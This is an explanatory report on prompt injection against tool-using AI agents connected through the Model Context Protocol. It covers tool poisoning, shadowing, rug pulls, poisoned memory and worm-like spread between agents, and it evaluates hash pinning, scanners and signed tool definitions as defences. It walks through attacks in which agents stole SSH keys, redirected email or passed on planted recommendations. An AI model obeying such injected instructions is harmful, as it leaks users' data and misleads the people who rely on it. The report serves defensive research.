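# Prompt Injection in Tool-Using AI Agents: Schema, Provenance and Tool-Descriptor Checks

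## How outside text reaches a tool-using agent

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. The term dates from 2022, when the usual worry was a person typing trick requests into a chatbot. Since then developers have connected models to email, calendars, files and company databases, so models now read a lot of text that neither their users nor their developers wrote, and they can act on it. Security engineers have proposed checking the descriptions of the tools a model can use, the structure of the data those tools return, and where the data came from. What each check can catch depends on how the text reaches the model.

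### The agent's loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and read their results. In the working definition from *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), the system receives a goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, revises its plan based on the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. A person checks the work far less often than the system acts.

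A user asks a calendar assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Priya to Friday afternoon if there is room. The software adds this request to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context already holds the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as `find_events` and `move_event`. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it outputs a short structured request that names `find_events` and gives Thursday and Friday as the dates. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which now lists two events on Thursday and one on Friday morning.

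The model runs again on the longer context and outputs a request for `move_event`, with the meeting's identifier and a new time of 2 p.m. on Friday. The software may ask the user to confirm. If the user agrees, the tool makes the change and reports success. The software appends that report to the context, and the model runs a third time and writes a sentence telling the user that the meeting has moved.

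The growing context is the model's only source of information about the task. Each tool result is added to it, so whatever someone typed into the notes field of Thursday's meeting is part of the input when the model produces its request about Friday.

### Hosts, clients, servers and their messages

Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's own machine or someone else's. The host creates a separate client for each server, a component that handles only that connection. In the example, the assistant is the host and the calendar company might run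 the server.

The clients are separate, but the host collects the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model. A tool descriptor from a weather server can therefore appear in the same context as one from the calendar server.

To learn what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server answers with an array of tool descriptors. A tool descriptor is what a server tells the model about a tool, and a harmless one for the calendar could look like this:

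```json
{
  "name": "find_events",
  "title": "Find calendar events",
  "description": "Lists the user's events between two dates.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Last day, YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
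    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "events": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "object" } }
    },
    "required": ["events"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs these messages, defines each field. The `name` identifies the tool in calls, and the optional `title` is a label for people. The `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does; Microsoft (2026) describes it as the metadata an agent reads to decide how and when to call the tool. The `inputSchema` lists the arguments the tool accepts, with a type and usually a short explanation for each. The `outputSchema`, which a server may omit, does the same for structured results.

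Annotations are optional hints about a tool's behaviour, for instance that it only reads data. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as the protocol's maintainers point out in a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The other message, `tools/call`, carries the name of a tool and its arguments. The server's reply has a `content` field, which can contain text, images, audio, links or embedded documents. The reply may also include structured data, which must match the output schema if the server has declared one. A failed call can also return a result, marked with an error flag. The specification recommends that clients pass these errors, including the text the server wrote, to the model so that it can correct its request and try again.

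Older accounts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe an opening handshake and a lasting session between client and server. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol-level sessions, as MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) records, and each request now carries its own version and capability data. The tool list can still change, and a server can notify subscribed clients when it does. A client would then normally fetch the list again, and the host would update what the model sees, possibly mid-conversation.

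### Three places where a server's text enters the context

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, identify three points where a server's text enters the agent's context and match each to a stage of the task.

The model reads the tool description during planning, when it selects which tool to call, if any. The description is free text with no limit on its length or content, unlike the tool's name, which should stay within 128 characters and use only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, insert the description into the context word for word. Shaikh and Montaruli aimed 26 of their 45 test scenarios at this field, partly because it was the only entry point exposed by all twelve frameworks they tested.

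The descriptions inside the input schema affect the model's output most directly when it constructs the arguments for a call. In the calendar descriptor, these are the two notes on date format. A person reviewing the tool could easily skip them as technical details, but the model processes them like any other text. They are also present during planning, because the whole descriptor normally arrives at once.

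The model receives the tool result after the call and uses it to produce its next step. For the calendar assistant, the result contains event titles, times, attendees and notes. The server may only be passing on text that someone else wrote. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can write the notes, and a non-malicious calendar server will deliver them unchanged.

Servers can also supply documents and ready-made prompt templates through other MCP messages, and these raise much the same problem as results do.

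Hosts vary in how much outside text they show the model. According to client guidance from the Model Context Protocol, passing every tool definition to the model at the start of each conversation is reasonable for a handful of tools but wasteful for hundreds. The guidance compares roughly 150,000 tokens of definitions with about 2,000 under "progressive discovery", in which the model searches a catalogue of tools and the host loads a full definition only when the task needs it. (A token is the unit in which models process text, often a word or part of one.) Some hosts also let the model write a short program that calls several tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Intermediate results then pass from tool to tool, and only the program's final output enters the context. Both designs reduce the amount of outside text the model reads, but any that enters the context has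 the same status as before.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and enters text meant to make a chatbot ignore its developer's instructions. The attack affects only that user's own conversation.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions arrive in material the model reads during a task. The attacker places text where a model is likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page, or sends it in an email that an assistant will process. This requires no access to the victim's device or account. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves. Text on a page could steer the model even when the person viewing the page couldn't see it. The researchers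 compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

The systems in that paper could do less than present agents, which can have access to a mailbox, a file store and a command line in one session. Attacks through a calendar, which were still hypothetical then, have also been demonstrated. The MCP maintainers' March 2026 post cites one that combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

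### Why the model has no reliable boundary

Developers of older software faced a similar problem and largely solved it. If a website builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type, it can end up running a visitor's text as a command. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the database language. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets the input as a command.

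Language models do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It processes instructions and data in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, attributes the problem to the input, where trusted and untrusted text form a single stream of tokens.

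Special tags mark which text in the model's input comes from the system's developer, which from the user and which from a tool, and training teaches models to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Why they fall short is partly an empirical question, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by examining the models' internals.

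Researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text. The wording of a passage was enough to produce the internal signature of a role, even when the tag contradicted it.

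The signature seems to have a strong bearing on how agents behave. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

Still, models do not obey everything they read. In another of the group's tests, an agent had to summarise a web page that hid a conventional injected command. All but one of the models followed the command in 2% of trials or fewer; gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that this resistance owes more to familiarity with known attacks than to a firm grasp of where text came from. If so, it may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Either way, tags and training only reduce the chance that an injection succeeds. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a remedy that guarantees protection, as parameterised queries do for SQL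 injection.

### Tool poisoning and injection through results

Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool descriptor. Invariant Labs, the security company that introduced the term, classed it as a specialised form of indirect injection in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, has a separate entry for it. Shaikh and Montaruli use the term more broadly. Their 25 classes of "MCP tool poisoning" include injection through tool results, so their overall figures cover more than descriptors.

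The narrower sense is useful because a poisoned descriptor and a poisoned result come from different people and reach the model at different times. To poison the descriptor of `find_events`, an attacker must run the server or be able to alter what it sends, whereas sending the user an invitation may be enough to poison the result. The host loads the descriptor into the context, often before the user has asked for anything, and it can influence the model even if the model never calls that tool. An event's notes have no effect until a call returns them.

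The two kinds of text also serve different purposes. An event's notes don't need to contain instructions for the assistant, so a developer can at least hope to train a model to ignore any it finds there. But a tool description is meant to tell the model when to use the tool and how to fill in the arguments, and an agent that ignored it would use the tool badly. A harmful sentence in a descriptor therefore appears among sentences the model is supposed to follow.

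### Change, form and origin

The checks on these channels use hashes, schemas and provenance. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard function computes from a text. In practice any edit to the text changes the hash, so comparing the current hash of the `find_events` descriptor with a stored one shows whether the descriptor has changed. A schema is a formal statement of which fields a piece of data must have and what type of value each may hold, so checking the calendar's reply against one shows whether the reply has the right form. Provenance is a record of which source a piece of data came from and what it passed through. For the notes on Thursday's meeting, that source might be an outside guest whom the user has never met.

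## How an agent's own output carries injected instructions onward

Suppose an instruction injected into meeting notes reaches one assistant during one task. The assistant's output can spread its effects further, because people act on that output, other agents take it as input, and software stores it for later sessions. A poisoned suggestion is a recommendation, next step or message in an agent's output that originates in an injected instruction. The people and agents who read it may never see the original text.

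### From a ticket to a recommendation

Suppose a software company gives its support staff an agent that can read tickets. Someone posing as a customer files a ticket about invoices that will not export. In the middle of the complaint, they insert an instruction telling any AI system that reads it to recommend a particular repair program from a particular download site. An employee asks the agent to summarise the ticket and propose a fix. The agent fetches the ticket through a tool and writes that the customer cannot export invoices, that the fault began after the last update, and that installing the repair program will fix it. It includes the download link.

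The ticket contained a command addressed to a machine, which an employee would probably have found odd. The summary contains ordinary technical advice and appears to come from the company's own assistant. The software also now stores the text under the model's role, whereas it had at least tagged the ticket as a tool result.

The source is lost because the model generates new text from everything in its context, and nothing in that text reliably records which input a given sentence came from. An agent can name the ticket as its source, but the model generates that citation too, so the injection may influence it.

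*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced poisoned tool results through the memory systems that agents use between sessions. These systems sometimes stored the whole text word for word, sometimes a rewording that kept the meaning, and sometimes a fragment. A search for the original string would find only the word-for-word copies, so the researchers used a language model to judge matches. They also tracked entries that appear later, when an agent acts on a poisoned memory and the system stores a record of that session too. Such an entry describes the agent's own past behaviour and derives from the attacker's text indirectly, through the earlier memory.

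### A person who acts on a suggestion

The employee may install the program. Published tests measure whether a poisoned suggestion reaches the user, which is easier to establish than whether the user follows it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted a rule in a file of standing preferences that agents consult. The rule told the agents to recommend a particular credit card. A fictional user then asked for help with everyday spending. In ten trials for each model, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, recommended the card every time, and GPT-5.2 did so four times. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 recommended it once and Opus 4.7 never did.

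Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that meet the test's definition of success. That rate can leave out cases in which the agent suggests the harmful action to a person instead of taking it. In another of the group's tests, a preferences file told the agent to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. GPT-5.2 never ran the installation, so its attack success rate was 0%, but it had not treated the instruction as harmful. In one case, it shortened the requirement in its own words, moved it to the project's main instruction file, which the software loads at the start of every session, and told the user to install the package. A user who did so would have completed an attack that the test counted as failed.

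People can question a recommendation, of course, but they need some reason to doubt it. The summary of the ticket gives the employee none.

### Another agent

Suppose the support agent instead passes its proposed fix to a second agent, one that can install software. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measured how readily an assistant acts on what another agent tells it. The assistant had access to a fictional user's emails, records and calendar, and negotiated with an external agent offering travel, property or insurance services. In 253 attacks, the external agent tried to cause an unauthorised action or an unwanted purchase, always with a justification that suited the task. One attack proposed cancelling the user's medical appointments to make house-hunting less stressful. Another 611 attacks sought private information.

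Averaged over the three kinds of service, the attacks on actions and purchases succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5 and 11% against Claude Sonnet 4. Both models completed about 96% of the required parts of their plans, so the difference does not come from Sonnet 4 doing less of the work. Sonnet 4 was much less resistant to the privacy attacks, which succeeded 73% of the time against it and 85% against GPT-5.

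The external agent in these conversations is hostile. The results show that an assistant will often act on a plausible message from another agent, but they do not show how often an honest agent passes on an injection it has read. To test this, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm*) built an email assistant that stores incoming messages and retrieves related ones whenever it drafts an email. They gave it 20 employees' mailboxes from the public Enron archive, each with 100 emails, and added a message telling the model to repeat the message's instructions in its output and to disclose private details from other emails.

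When the assistant worked with 20 retrieved emails, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts carried both the injected instructions and private data. The researchers then fed the output of one mailbox into the next, along chains of 20, making sure that the assistant had the poisoned message in its context. More than 90% of the outputs still contained the full instructions and some private data up to the eleventh mailbox. By the twentieth, the share fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model was reading. The researchers counted only identical copies, and including reworded instructions that still worked would have raised the figures.

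All of this took place in the researchers' own application, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the later conference version, reports that the worm spread from each compromised client to 20 new ones within one to three days, again among test assistants. A review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), accepts the work as proof that such a worm is feasible, but not as evidence of one on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a research demonstration of similar spread between agents built on OpenClaw, a widely used agent system.

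### The agent's stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat themselves. If the support agent records the repair program as the known fix for export errors, it can recommend the program for every later ticket about such errors, even after someone has closed or deleted the first ticket.

The evidence on how easily outside text gets into memory is mixed. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues tried to get agents to alter their own memory files by showing them untrusted content, but this did not readily work. They give no success rate for these attempts, and they planted the text themselves in their main experiments. Yang and colleagues poisoned a single tool result and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, in 155 sequences across five memory systems. Every session started with a fresh context, so the poison could influence later tasks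 only through memory. All five systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees.

A likely reason for the difference is what writes to memory. In Claude Code and Codex, as Gadgil and colleagues set them up, memory consists of text files that the agent must choose to edit. In Yang and colleagues' setup, software sends the record of each finished session, including tool results, to a memory system that extracts and stores the parts it selects as useful, so the agent's caution about editing a trusted file has no effect on what is stored.

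An instruction stored in an agent's memory can still affect what it does in later sessions. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted a rule that favoured one option in a later ranking, then gave Claude Code the ranking task, in some cases after sessions of unrelated work. With no sessions in between, the agent followed the rule in 35% of 120 cases when it ran on GPT-5 and in 25% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. After four intervening sessions, the figures were 30% and 20%.

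An injection can also persist after a model recognises it. When Opus 4.7 met the credit-card rule, it told the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection, ignored it and offered to delete it. It did not delete the rule unasked, which is reasonable with a user's own files. In the multi-session tests, the rule was still there at the end of nine sequences out of ten. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user who later switches to a cheaper model, perhaps because they are near a usage limit, would expose that model to the same text.

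### A business record that a later agent reads

Agents also write to places that people rarely think of as memory, such as the resolution field of a ticket, an expense summary or a shared document. Wang and colleagues designed their main experiment around such deliverables. In one of their examples, an expense record names a travel company as the party to reimburse. The agent reads an imported note that names a different payee for future summaries, and it saves this as a rule. In a new session, with the note gone, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent delivers a complete one with the wrong payee.

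The group ran 192 similar cases three times on each of four setups, which paired OpenClaw and Claude Code with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the setup, the agent stored the injected rule in 75% to 92% of attempts. When it had stored the rule, the agent followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks. Together, these rates mean that 49% to 63% of all attempts ended with the attacker's value in the finished work.

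These rates are probably higher than they would be for an agent that merely comes across a hostile page. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and if the agent stored nothing, the researchers prompted it once more. The experiment is closer to someone in an office importing a file of procedures without reading every line and telling the agent to follow them. That surely happens, but the user's request then does much of what the attacker would otherwise have to do.

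On average, in 56% of the cases with a stored rule, the agent used the attacker's value, completed the task properly and showed no irregularity such as looping or contradicting itself. Checking only whether the agent had done its job would not have revealed the attack in these cases. The attacker's value appeared in 78% of transaction summaries, 70% of review records and 85% of exports of shared documents.

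The experiment stops when the agent has written the record, before any other agent reads it. One result from Gadgil and colleagues bears on that next step. They planted a rule that every new program file in a project must contain code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Haiku 4.5 complied in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later sessions, when it wrote a second program in the same project. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent finding the code in the existing file and becoming less suspicious of it. This is plausible for the six pairs of sessions in which the first had produced such a file, but it cannot explain why the agent complied the second time in the other four. The planted rule also remained in place throughout. In a separate set of ten single sessions, the model complied eight times, so chance may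 account for some of the rise.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying to plant recommendations in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct promotional prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The prompts sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and similar links. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

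The senders were real businesses, including a security vendor, not criminal groups. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including ready-made code for adding such buttons to websites. Several of the prompts concerned health or financial services, where a skewed recommendation could do more damage than one for invoicing software.

Microsoft confirmed only that the attempts were made. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor because of a poisoned recommendation is explicitly hypothetical. The delivery also differs from that of the support ticket. The click submits the text as the user's own message, so inspecting tool results would not reveal it.

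Other finds had more obviously hostile aims. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler discovered websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Gadgil and colleagues cite a campaign documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious add-ons from ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills, poisoned agents' memory files so that the attackers' instructions would persist. That campaign relied on users installing an add-on, whereas in the laboratory studies of Yang and Wang the agent only had to read a document or a tool result.

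### What is left for a check to find

A filter on incoming tickets has one chance to catch the original instruction. If it misses, the copies arrive by routes the filter does not cover, such as a memory entry, a message from a colleague's agent, or a field in a record. The copies may also no longer look like an attack. Opus 4.7's stated reasons for suspecting the credit-card rule were that it was a financial rule in a general file, it contradicted another rule about brand neutrality, and its wording was oddly insistent. Those reasons may not reflect what drove the model's output, but the clues are real. The package requirement that GPT-5.2 rewrote had none of them, because it was a single line in a list of testing notes, in the file where such notes belong.

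Inspecting memory directly has limits too. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a shopping page with an image containing an instruction to favour one product in future. The agent later did so in 48 of 120 runs (40%), against 2.5% of runs with a clean image. In six of those 48 runs, the researchers had found no complete rule in memory. They suggest that some of the influence escaped their inspection or took another route.

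A check on the output can catch an instruction that copies itself. Cohen and colleagues built one that flags drafts whose wording overlaps too much with the emails the assistant has just read. On emails similar to those used to build it, the check caught every worm message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. On Hillary Clinton's published emails, a different archive, it caught 94% of worm messages and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless drafts. Tuning it to catch every worm message there would have meant flagging 86% of the harmless drafts. The group did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

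Even a perfect version of the check would not help the employee with the support ticket, because it depends on copied wording and the summary shares little wording with the instruction behind it. The summary contains advice to install a program, written by an agent the company trusts, and support agents give advice like that every day. Whether the advice is sound depends on where it came from, which the text does not show. The software still has this information when it passes the ticket to the model. To use it later, developers have to record it at that point and keep it attached through every rewriting, which is the purpose of labels that follow data through a system.

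## The case for pinning tool descriptors

Tool descriptors are easier to check than support tickets or meeting notes, which are new text each time and so have no earlier copy to compare with. An agent's software may load the same descriptor hundreds of times, and the wording should change only when the tool's developer releases an update. Pinning means storing the descriptor that the user approved, or its hash, and comparing every later version with it.

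### The disclosure of April 2025

Invariant Labs recommended pinning in the April 2025 notice that introduced the term "tool poisoning". Its researchers had tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a server whose one tool appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents as an extra argument. When a user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's private SSH key and Cursor's server settings file, which typically holds credentials for other services, and sent both to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of it, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

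For a second demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers. The trusted server offered a tool for sending email. The malicious one again offered a tool for adding numbers, but its description now included a false rule about how to use the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead, even though the task did not require the adding tool. This attack, which Invariant Labs called shadowing, works because the host puts the descriptors of all connected servers into one context. *Jumping the line*, a post published the same month by the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that asking users to approve each tool call does not help against a description that takes effect before any call.

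The notice also described rug pulls, which are harmful changes to a tool made after the user has approved it. Some hosts asked for approval when the user installed a server, but the server could later send a different description. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) cites a demonstration involving WhatsApp messages, in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use. The agency adds that trusted servers can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change.

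A rug pull combined with shadowing would be hard for a user to trace. The user might have read all of the original descriptor, and the log of the agent's actions would show only trusted tools. Invariant Labs demonstrated that the attacks worked on a popular product at the time, but gave no success rates.

Invariant Labs proposed that hosts show users the full tool descriptions, that developers put stricter boundaries between servers, and that clients verify each description against a hash or checksum before using the tool. The protocol has no such check built in, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, and MCP's developers have rejected a report about rug pulls.

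### How pinning works

After the client receives the descriptor in response to its `tools/list` request, it rewrites the descriptor in a fixed form before hashing it. These messages are in JSON, where field order has no meaning, so a server may send `name` before `description` in one response and after it in another. Hashing the raw text would then raise a false alarm.

Differences in white space can also make an unchanged description look changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared descriptions in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, with hashes that a security scanner had stored. The first comparison flagged 781 descriptions as changed, but 34 of them were flagged only because the scanner had stripped white space before hashing and the comparison had not.

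Next, the software hashes the rewritten descriptor and shows the descriptor to a person. If the person approves, it stores the hash with the server's identity and the tool's name. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it repeats the rewriting and hashing and compares the result with the stored hash. If the two match, it passes the descriptor to the model. If they differ or no hash is stored, it withholds the tool until a person approves it.

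The comparison must happen before the host adds the descriptor to the context. A check at call time would miss the shadowing attack, in which the agent never calls the malicious tool.

Most pinning systems rely on trust on first use, meaning they compare later versions of a descriptor with the first one seen or approved. Remote-login programs have long worked this way, remembering a computer's key from the first connection and warning the user if it later changes. The procedure does not establish that the first version deserved trust.

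### A worked example

The calendar assistant's `find_events` tool has the description "Lists the user's events between two dates." If the calendar company adds the sentence "Times are in the user's own time zone" and leaves every other field alone, the hash of the whole descriptor no longer matches the approved one, so the software withholds the tool until someone approves the new version. This change is harmless and probably useful, but comparing hashes can't establish that, because adding a page of hostile instructions would also produce a different hash.

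Suppose a developer hashes only the `description` field to save effort, with g₁ as the approved value. The calendar company then changes the note on the `from` argument from "First day, YYYY-MM-DD" to "First day, DD-MM-YYYY". The hash is still g₁, so the software accepts the descriptor. The model reads the new note and writes its dates differently.

| Version of `find_events` | Hash of the description only | Hash of the whole descriptor |
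|---|---|---|
| Approved version | g₁ | h₁ |
| Same content, fields sent in another order | g₁ | h₁ |
| Sentence on time zones added to the description | g₂ | h₂ |
| Date format changed in the note on `from` | g₁ | h₃ |

An attacker can hide an instruction in a parameter's note on date format as easily as in the tool's main description, so the hash has to cover every field the model reads. Depending on the host, that may include the title and the output schema. It also includes the server's instructions, an optional text outside the individual descriptors that explains how to use the server. The hash also needs to cover annotations because, although the model may never read them, a host that trusts the server may use them to decide whether a call needs the user's confirmation.

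The best argument for pinning is that it detects a changed tool descriptor without having to recognise an attack. A filter can miss an instruction worded in an unfamiliar way, and a model can follow it, but the new wording still changes the hash. The check is also deterministic, unlike one that relies on a language model's judgment.

Bharti's figures provide a second argument for pinning, which is that it reduces the number of checks needed to keep a scanner's verdicts up to date. Bharti followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past would catch only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Rechecking a description whenever its hash changed would catch every change to a description already on file. This would take about 39 checks a day, compared with about 2,700 a day for going through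 the whole catalogue once a week. Bharti still recommends an occasional full sweep, mainly to reach newly listed servers.

### MCP-Scan

Ten days after its disclosure, Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan, a tool that included pinning. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the user starts the scanner with a single command. It finds the configuration files of installed hosts, connects to the servers they list and retrieves their tool descriptions. It hashes the tools to detect changes since an earlier scan and checks the descriptions for suspicious content.

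This version ran only when the user called it, so if a server changed its description after a scan, the agent would read the new text until the next one. A later proxy mode removed that gap for users who kept a separate process running between the host and its servers. The announcement shows an example scan but gives no measurements of attacks caught or false alarms. The old package now installs a scanner from the security company Snyk instead, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*. Snyk still lists detecting rug pulls through hashing among the scanner's features.

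### mcp-context-protector

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced a program that sits permanently between the host and a server. It looks like an ordinary MCP server to the host and forwards messages to the real one. The company preferred this to a scanner because a scan at installation cannot detect changes introduced by later software updates.

When the user first adds a server, mcp-context-protector blocks all of the server's features. It also withholds the tool descriptions, so they cannot influence the model before the user approves the server. To approve it, the user has to open a separate command-line program, read the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions, and confirm that they trust the server. The program makes terminal control characters visible, because an attacker can use them to hide text from the user that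 the model would still read. Once the user approves, the program saves the configuration on the user's computer.

If the server later adds a tool or changes a tool's description or parameters, the program blocks that tool and leaves the approved ones working. If the server's instructions change, the program blocks the whole server. Blocking the whole server makes sense because its instructions can affect the use of every tool it offers.

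According to the documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the comparison covers server instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas, but ignores the order of tools and parameters. The program runs the comparison when it connects to the server and again when the server reports that its tools have changed. It identifies a server by its web address or by the command that starts it, so a user who makes even a trivial change to that command must approve the server again from the beginning.

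Trail of Bits released the program as a beta and published no tests of it against attacks. The missing tests matter little for the comparison itself, because hashes and exact comparisons are well understood, but nobody can predict from the design whether users will read what they approve.

mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), an early comment on a security blog, raised two practical objections. The first was that developers would have to configure their servers through Trail of Bits' wrapper and would lose the convenience of the server stores that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were building. The second was that chaining several such gateways is impractical, so developers would choose one that also handled tasks like caching and monitoring. Trail of Bits has partly answered the first objection with a command that finds the configuration files of six common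 hosts and adds the wrapper to them. The second looks like a fair prediction of how pinning may spread. For example, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a component that inspects every tool call and response, includes an alert for any tool whose schema differs from a stored baseline.

### ETDI

The third design adds signatures. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to the protocol in which a provider signs each tool's definition with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that exact definition. A provider who changes anything in the definition must give it a new version number and sign it again.

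When the client receives a tool definition, it verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks for a version the user approved earlier. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool. If the version number is unchanged, the client hashes the content and compares the result with the stored hash. A mismatch means someone changed the definition without changing its version number, so the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again. It also asks for approval if the version is newer. If the version is older, it logs a warning and follows the host's policy, which may be to allow, warn or block. Finally, the client stores the version, the hash and the permissions the user granted.

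*ETDI* uses "tool poisoning" in an unusual way. Its example is a malicious document scanner that impersonates a legitimate one by copying its name, description and claimed publisher. Signatures are a good defence against this because the impostor does not have the real company's key. But the claim that ETDI counters tool poisoning does not apply to the attack that Invariant Labs described, because a provider can validly sign a descriptor that contains an injected instruction.

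Bhatt and colleagues offer a reasoned security analysis and a modified version of MCP's Python software to show that the design is feasible, but they did not measure how it performs against attacks. *ETDI* leaves open whether the client repeats the check before each call. A later survey, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), describes the design as having the host verify the signature both when loading a tool and when calling it.

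### What signatures require, and what they establish

Signatures need infrastructure that pinning alone does not. Providers have to keep their private keys secret, clients need a reliable way to get the right public keys, and someone has to revoke stolen keys. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge these requirements and the need for both tool providers and hosts to adopt the scheme. Trail of Bits described ETDI as a potentially robust solution if it were widely adopted, and offered its own wrapper for people to use in the meantime.

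Bhatt and colleagues respond by building on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. An identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts, would then manage tool providers' identities and could quickly withdraw a compromised credential. An operating system or a registry could also do some of this work. According to Stanley in *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, Microsoft plans a Windows registry of MCP servers that would require code signing and restrict silent changes to tool definitions. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes another extension to the protocol, which applies when a host admits a server and leaves later changes to separate monitoring software.

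Even with perfect key management, a signature shows only who published a descriptor, not whether it is safe. The publisher may be dishonest, or an attacker may have broken into the publisher's systems and inserted text before the signing. *MCPGuard* (2025) argues that hashes and signatures were developed for programs and binary files, whereas attacks on MCP often rely on what the meaning of a text leads a model to do.

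Signatures on code have the same limit. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that did its advertised job while leaking confidential data through a connection it was allowed to use. Their defence starts fresh copies of the tool for each call and gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive, without trying to establish whether the code is malicious. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, whereas other defences let data out in 6% to 75% of runs. Somebody must still label the data and decide which destinations may receive it. The defence limits leaks but does not stop a tool from sending a harmful command to a service it is allowed to contact.

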